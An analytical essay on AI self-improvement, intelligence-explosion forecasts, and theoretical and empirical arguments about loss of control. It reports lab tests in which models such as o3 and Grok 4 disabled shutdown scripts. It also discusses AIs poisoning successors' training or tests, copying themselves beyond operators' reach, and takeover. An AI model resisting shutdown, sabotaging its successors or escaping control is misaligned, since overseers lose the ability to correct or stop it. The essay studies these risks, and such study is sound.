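Enough chips already exist to run the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues describe. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. In October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per human researcher per day. The main limit on the loop is therefore what the agents can do without supervision, though most of those chips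 also serve paying customers.

### Ramez Naam's sceptical case

In a September 2026 guest essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist who foresaw the spread of cheap solar power and batteries, used the company figures to argue against an intelligence explosion. He expects extremely rapid progress and thinks AI is already superhuman in some fields where a computer can check every answer, such as chess and formal proofs. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

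Put on the scale where a self-sustaining loop has strength 1, this makes the present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a loop still helps. If people improve AI by 1%, the better AI brings a further 0.1% to 0.2%, that improvement brings a smaller one, and so on. For a loop of strength *s*, the total is

$$1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The total is 1.11 at *s* = 0.1 and 1.25 at *s* = 0.2. If Naam is right, AI should progress about 11% to 25% faster than it would without the feedback, and the pace should then settle.

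Much of his case concerns the gap between AI performance on tests and in real research. He starts from OpenAI's September data, which cover January to July. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. He compares this with benchmark results, from which METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about three hours. A rule of thumb from Epoch AI, based on its general capability index, implies about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* also predicted about 11 hours by July 2026.

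| Estimate at 80% success | Task length | Multiple of OpenAI's 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 hours | 16 |
| Implied by benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra | 11 hours | 44 |
| Forecast in *AI 2027* | 11 hours | 44 |

Fully automated research would require AI to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months, with few failures. Naam also cites Anthropic's chart of its research work, in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

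Naam accepts that OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not the same, but he is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that human maintainers would reject many solutions that pass a well-known programming test. The gap between benchmarks and real research concerns how long a task AI can do now. It can't show how strong the loop is, because that depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Real research could be 44 times harder than the benchmarks, and AI could still be getting better at it just as quickly.

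OpenAI's November figures suggest that it is. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they succeeded on 46% of the shorter group of tasks and 35% of the longer group. If success keeps falling at about that rate as tasks get longer, agents now manage 23% on tasks of roughly 11 to 14 hours, four to five times as long as in March. That is a doubling about every three months, much like METR's benchmark trend. This is a rough extrapolation, and the change in what researchers delegate could account for some of the increase.

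Smith is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that the dispute has much practical importance, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. But the difference is large for control, because without an explosion people would have until 2040 to learn how to supervise such systems, instead of a year or two.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The most direct measurement of acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

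The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data.

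The result depended on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would instead suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect from outside the companies.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its share of the 1.9 is a factor of about 1.72, and the formula above gives a loop strength of about 0.42. That is two to four times Naam's figure but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. It may be too high, because progress can speed up temporarily as AI takes over new kinds of task.

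Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. An estimate of 1.4 gives a loop strength of about 0.24, near the top of Naam's range. At OpenAI, an internal version of the same kind of index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for a period starting in late 2024.

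A doubling can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to training by reward and to models that reason at length before answering. AI was doing very little AI research then. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

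Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's estimate is better evidence than any company's count of code, but for now the public has to take the doubling, and especially the 80%, partly on trust.

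### What experts expected

METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Such underestimates have been common. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

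This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an AI slowdown that rest only on progress seeming implausibly fast. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, since test scores and company revenue can beat expectations without any feedback loop. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's 26% and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year, but the early part of such a curve can't show whether the last tasks will be much harder than the rest.

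In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the relevant evidence but also have more reason to believe in their own products. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at research for their own use, which is why METR's access to unreleased models was so valuable.

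The most prominent expert judgement is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. As Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, points out, they say that an explosion is far from certain. Their case is that it is possible and would leave little time to react. Agreement on that among rival companies and independent academics is hard to put down to one company's interests. They make three requests to governments:

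1. **See what is happening.** Companies would report how far AI has automated their research, how fast their models improve and how they divide their research spending. Auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do in American nuclear power plants.
2. **Be able to slow it.** Governments could make safety measures a condition of further development, limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres. They could also develop methods for checking that rival countries keep an agreement.
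3. **Prepare for the effects.** This covers emergency plans for a loss of control, defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and safeguards to keep governments' own use of AI within the law.

Reporting would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happens, because it would supply the data that Cunningham and colleagues lack. Limits on growth are riskier. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

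### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

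Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training runs. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

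The waiting period would lengthen what Ord calls generation time. With a 90-day wait, a company that would otherwise complete a generation every three months would take six, so it would progress half as fast. A company that could do it in one month would take four. The rule would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one and give people time to examine each model before it influenced its successor.

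David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. There are grounds for suspicion, since large companies can afford auditors and legal staff more easily than small ones, and a slower race suits whoever is ahead. Amodei made his September call as Anthropic prepared for what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described as possibly the largest stock-market launch ever. But the waiting period and the power to block training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge applies more strongly to its redactions, which may keep a dangerous recipe from spreading but also protect trade secrets.

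OpenAI has already seen how hard it is to slow only part of the research. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure computing environments. Within a week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Researchers made up for about 85% of that fall by using more computing power on other models. A law that delayed only a company's newest model would leave the same chips free for other research.

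## Why people might lose control: the theoretical case

Amodei's waiting period would help only if people could find out what was wrong with a model before it started building the next one. A fast self-improvement loop makes that harder. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them. An engineer who hasn't worked on the training code for a year may not spot a fault in it. Companies can also use AI to do the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

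Each release would also be a bigger step. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its progress speeds up tenfold. If it keeps to its schedule, each new model will represent what used to be five years of progress. Ord warns that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before facing very powerful ones. If the company instead releases models ten times as often, its reviewers will have about 18 days for each.

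A misaligned AI that does research helps to make its successors, and it might tamper with their training data or with the tests they have to pass. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the successors. Ord thinks a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

The best reply is that AI would speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues say that AI systems working on their own have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. They expect that defences could keep pace with attacks in largely digital fields such as computer security, but they are less hopeful where the defence needs physical work. For example, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

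Control of AI falls somewhere between these cases. Searching a model for hidden flaws is digital work, and AI could do a great deal of it. Deciding to stop a profitable project, or passing a law, requires people to meet and argue, and AI can't make that ten times faster. This is roughly why Ord expects a speed-up to favour the processes that create risk over the ones that reduce it. Safety research may also be worthless if the AI doing it is misaligned, and a bad safety method can look fine until the system it is meant to restrain has a reason to misbehave.

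### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Poor oversight would matter much less if AIs had no reason to act against people. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that giving an AI harmless goals would not make it safe. He described several tendencies, or "drives", that he expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have unless its designers counteracted them.

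In the talk that went with the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. If somebody gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win at chess, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. It would have these reasons even if it didn't fear death or dislike anyone. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while very smart people kept disputing it.

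In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. He listed five such means: surviving, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People therefore can't assume that a machine will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of π than one that values human welfare.

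Together the two theses support an argument for loss of control:

1. A highly capable AI could have a final goal that conflicts with what people want.
2. For almost any goal that extends into the future, an AI is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps the goal and gains resources.
3. People can switch the AI off or change its goal, and they hold resources it could use.
4. The AI therefore often has a reason to stop people from doing these things.
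5. If it is capable enough to succeed, and nothing outweighs that reason, people lose control.

Bostrom qualified the thesis himself. An AI might change its own goals if that made its promises credible to others. Gaining resources may not be worth the effort if rivals of similar power already hold them. People may also know what an AI has reason to seek without knowing how it will seek it. But Bostrom did not think that a modest goal makes an AI safe. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use spare resources to check the number again and again. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so the AI has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside for it.

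*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals. Suppose the chess robot gives up chess for gardening. It pursues chess for as long as that is its goal, and neglecting the game afterwards isn't irrational because it no longer wants to play. If this is right, an AI could let people rewrite its goals without being irrational. But the argument is about what rationality requires, and developers need to know what trained systems will do. A robot trained to win as many games as possible over a year might learn to avoid changes that would lower its total, even if accepting them would be rational.

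### Turner's theorem

Examples like the chess robot don't show how many goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result about this for a simplified kind of agent. Its world is a *Markov decision process*, a finite set of states with actions that move the agent between them, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. In their main theorem, the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it ends up matters.

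Suppose a robot is at a fork. If it goes left, it is shut down for good. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any one of three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four endings, one to each, in 24 ways. The robot heads for whichever ending has the 4, so shutdown is optimal in 6 cases and going right in 18. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be optimal in one case out of a thousand.

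The theorem extends this to more complicated worlds. It compares two sets of endings, where relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one and both sets are separate from all the other endings. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the larger set is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the smaller set is. Shutdown usually leads to a single dead end, while staying on leads to many endings, so for most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

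The proof depends on strong assumptions, most of which Turner and colleagues discuss:

- The agent acts optimally and can see the complete state of its world. Trained systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and most real tasks hide some of the state.
- Every shuffle counts equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. They try to reward what they want, although Turner and colleagues think it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.
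- *Power* means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet understand when such agents would disempower others.

The theorem therefore supports the part of the argument about staying switched on, for an ideal planner whose goal is unknown. It doesn't show that a language model trained by reward will become such a planner.

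### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is true only in a much weaker form than Bostrom needs. He distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to develop advanced technology.

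Gallow then asks what an AI, which he calls Sia, would do if its desires were picked at random. He lists all the ways the world could turn out and gives each a random value. For any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. One reason his results are weaker than Turner's is that Sia can care about what she does as well as where she ends up. For example, she might enjoy calculating π so much that she would not want to stop to turn humanity's atoms into computers.

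He does find three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results she can predict. Gallow sees no reason why this should favour gaining technology or intelligence, which tend to have unpredictable results.
- **More choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine later ones. Any of the ten is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so she waits nine times out of ten.
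- **Keeping her desires.** If Sia keeps her present desires, she can choose between two prizes. If she changes them, she will certainly take the first. That makes three possible outcomes, and two of them require her to keep her desires, so she keeps them about two times in three.

Even with these biases, an AI wouldn't necessarily try to preserve itself. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more choices later, so an agent biased towards having more choices is likely to play. He also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Similarly, an AI could be very unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is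 more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) raises a related difficulty. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two main accounts supports Bostrom's conclusion about the danger.

Gallow's objection is strong against the argument that catastrophe is the default because nobody knows what a superintelligence will want. It is weaker against the argument from the goals that companies have reason to build in. A company that sells agents for week-long projects trains them to finish those projects, and an agent can't finish if somebody switches it off on the third day. Gallow sets aside the more reassuring possibility that an AI trained for a task may want only to do that task, and that its developers may manage to include stopping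 when told. He concludes that the danger can't be identified from an armchair and needs careful empirical study.

### The off-switch game

Omohundro's robot resists shutdown because it is certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how a robot would behave if it wanted what was best for a person but was unsure what that was. In the model, the robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch.

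Take an action that is worth +10 to the person if she would like the result and −20 if she wouldn't. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she would. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

If it waits, a person who never errs will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

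Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, a robot never does worse by leaving its off switch alone and letting the person decide. It does strictly better whenever it thinks its action could turn out well or badly, because a person reaching for the switch is then useful evidence that the action was a mistake.

People do err, however. Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision one time in five:

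| What the robot does | Expected value if it is 60% sure | Expected value if it is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waits for a person who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 7.4 |

A robot that is 95% sure now does better by disabling the switch, because the threshold with this person is about 89%. If she erred only one time in a hundred, the threshold would be about 99.5%. These figures assume that she errs equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, but they also find that a confident robot will bypass an unreliable person. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

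This weakens the hope that the same design would restrain a superintelligence. Compared with such a machine, every adult is something like the toddler. As an AI gets better at judging what people want, it becomes more confident and sees more of their decisions as mistakes. Both changes make it more likely to act without asking. The person benefits if the AI's confidence is justified, but if it is 95% sure and wrong, she has lost her means of correcting it.

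Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much doubt is of little use. Extra doubt does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another, it could disable the switch, learn her wishes that way and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

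The game also begins with a robot whose aim is to benefit the person, which is a large part of what Good meant by "docile". Developers would still have to find out how to give a machine that aim.

### HAL's motives

HAL resists shutdown much as Omohundro's chess robot would, because disconnection would have stopped it from completing its mission. HAL also fears disconnection, but it would have had the same reason to keep the doors shut if it had no feelings.

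In the terms of the off-switch game, HAL is far too sure of itself and expects the crew to make mistakes. When its twin on Earth contradicts its diagnosis, it blames human error. A less certain HAL could have treated the crew's plan to disconnect it as evidence that something was wrong with it, which would have given it a reason to let them go ahead.

HAL ignores most of the other means on Bostrom's list. It doesn't try to gain computing power or copy itself, so it remains a single machine that Bowman can disable by removing its memory modules. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so the survival of any one machine may matter little to them as long as their goal survives. An AI that had copied itself might not bother to lock Bowman out, because its copies could keep running elsewhere after he removed every module. Chan and colleagues worry that more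 capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers and form persistent networks that are difficult to contain.

### Can anyone prove that a machine is safe?

One way to stop copies from escaping is to isolate a superintelligence and let it act only after a check has shown that the action is harmless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no check can do this perfectly. Their proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. In the 1930s Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general method can solve it for every program. The proof is short:

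1. Suppose there were a checker that could examine any program with any input and always correctly report whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since this is impossible, there is no such checker.

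The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence and applies just as well to any ordinary computer that could do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that this has been good enough in practice. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which would adapt as it learned and take in the state of the whole world. They may be right, but their doubt doesn't follow from the theorem.

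The proof also sets a very high standard, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as contained only if the check stops every harmful action and allows all others. A checker that allowed only actions it could prove harmless would sometimes block useful ones, but no theorem rules it out. Whether a machine restricted this way would still be worth having is a practical question. Alfonseca and colleagues think the hardest problems, such as epidemics and poverty, need a machine with fewer restrictions.

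Developers could also build only AIs that they can check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose assembling AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the AI always stops. Engineers have verified restricted programs in this way for uses such as train scheduling. But today's leading systems are trained networks, and nobody has a set of proven parts that could be assembled into something equally capable.

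Real computers have finite memory, which removes the halting problem in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that a checker could decide whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but that in the worst case the calculation would be too long to carry out. Like the halting proof, this result concerns the worst case, and a particular system may be much easier to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the impossibility result does not rule out practical work on AI safety. Aircraft engineers, for example, work without a proof that covers every possible aircraft and instead need good evidence about the one that will fly.

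### Takeover and gradual handover

An AI that copies itself and resists shutdown is trying to take over, whether or not anyone would say that it wants power. People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them. Companies needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

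The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money with AI could spend it on lobbying, and a government funded mainly by taxes on those companies would depend less on its voters. Each step might look sensible, and every AI might do exactly what its operator asked, so making each AI obedient would not be enough to keep people in control. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about deliberate abuse. A leader who wants to seize power needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, but would need fewer of them if AI performed key functions of the state.

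In a takeover, the AI would prevent people from using an off switch. After a gradual handover, people could still switch the systems off, but nobody would dare to, because hospitals, payrolls and power grids would stop as well. A gradual handover can also make a takeover easier. *Discovery*'s crew had given HAL control of the doors and the air long before it turned on them, which made it easier for HAL to kill crew members.

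The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on AI having goals of its own, so Gallow's objection doesn't apply to it. Its weak point is the assumption that people wouldn't stop the process, which would happen in public over years, while they still had votes and property and could change the law. An intelligence explosion would leave them much less time to respond.

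### Extinction or a normal technology

The starkest case for alarm is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Developers grow AI systems by training instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what the systems end up wanting. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally odd preferences, which a superintelligence could best satisfy in a world without people. They also think humanity would have only one attempt, because engineers can study and correct a weak AI but can't learn from a mistake with the first AI able to kill everyone.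 They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They think people can keep control with audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs, much as they do with other hazardous systems. They also doubt that an AI would suddenly pursue a harmless goal by catastrophic means. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone put it in charge of something important, and that one that took its instructions to absurd extremes would fail in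 those earlier jobs.

Their strongest point is that a machine's access matters, since HAL could do so much damage only because people gave it control of everything. But their reasons for expecting slow adoption apply least to AI companies, which do the research that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Regulators, old equipment and cautious managers slow adoption at hospitals and banks, while at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits to over 80% in about sixteen months.

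For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, training must produce goals that conflict with human survival, the AI must hide them or developers must ignore the signs, and the AI must then win. Instrumental convergence supports a conflict if the goals are wrong and the AI plans far ahead, but the theorems provide little evidence about how often training produces such an AI. This evidence doesn't justify near certainty that everyone would die.

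Much of the disagreement concerns whether a dangerous AI would fail in small jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that it would, which is reasonable if each system is only a little more capable than the last and behaves the same way whatever is at stake. In a fast loop of AI improving AI, the steps would be much larger. An AI that understood its situation would also have a reason to behave well in small jobs, because that would get it more important ones.

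## Laboratory tests of whether AI systems resist being stopped

Since 2025 several groups have done the kind of empirical work Gallow called for by testing whether language models accept shutdown. They give a model a job in a simulated setting, let it find out that somebody is about to switch it off or replace it, and record what it does. The most famous results come from 2025 models, and some newer models behave very differently in the same tests.

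### A maths quiz with a shutdown warning

The AI safety organisation Palisade Research described the best-known test in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model works through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it gets a message that the computer will shut down before it can finish. It can allow the shutdown, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3, the company's most capable model at the time, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

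Palisade had not told o3 to accept the shutdown, so it ran the test again with the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro now complied every time, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models had never resisted. Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs.

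*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later Palisade paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted much more often. The table adds two figures from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, one for no instruction and one for the system prompt.

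| What the researchers told Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow the shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |
| Allow it even if that interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, and put this above any other instruction | 2% |

In Palisade Research's 2025 tests, OpenAI's models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it into the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. OpenAI had trained the models to put those instructions ahead of the user's, and Palisade could not explain the result. In February 2026 Palisade demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

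### Staying alive or finishing the job

The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves or only to finish the maths. When Palisade asked them to explain, they often said they had disabled the script to complete the task. Such explanations are unreliable, and one model claimed it had been instructed to override the shutdown when it had been instructed to allow it. Warning a model that it would "never run again" increased resistance in every model, which fits self-preservation. But Palisade thought the models probably took the warning for fiction because it was so unrealistic.

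In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and read the model's reasoning. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went along with the shutdown at once.

- With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. Many of the other runs were fairly innocent, because the model tried to hand in its answers early or save its work.
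- When the researchers told it in advance to accept a shutdown, it complied in 84%.
- When they made clear that the shutdown came before every other instruction, and explained how to comply, it did so in 100%.
- When they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one, it still complied in 100%.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last two versions. All three models always complied when the shutdown came after they submitted their answers.

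These results count heavily against a strong survival drive, since a model that cared a great deal about its own existence would presumably have resisted most when it faced deletion. Palisade's original result has little weight of evidence in Good's sense, because a model that only wanted to finish the maths would have done the same. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. They see it as a sign that AI agents could cause accidents but as poor evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own.

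Palisade agreed with much of this. In the comments under its post, one of its researchers said that a survival drive was only one of their hypotheses, and mostly not one they found convincing. Palisade also says it found the behaviour on about its second attempt, so it had not searched through hundreds of scenarios for one that looked alarming. But it disputes that clear instructions are enough to stop the resistance. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's finding that even quite strict wording often fails to eliminate it, and Palisade's warning that AI models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they did not test it on Grok 4.

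The deeper disagreement is over whether it matters that the models were only trying to finish a task. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown for the same reason. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that this reasoning is what makes instrumental convergence dangerous, and that it will get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that a model which takes its goal from the prompt can also take a rule about shutdown from it. A model that carried its own goal from one conversation to the next might ignore the rule.

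That difference is real, but a rule in the prompt protects people only if someone thinks of it beforehand and words it well. Grok 4 mostly did not follow even the seemingly clear instruction "Allow yourself to be shut down."

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the experiments. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the resistance that persisted despite plain instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He is right that inferring the end of humanity from a maths quiz requires a great many further assumptions. But the results do refute the weaker claim that a model will always stop when its operator tells it to.

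### Blackmail in a staged company

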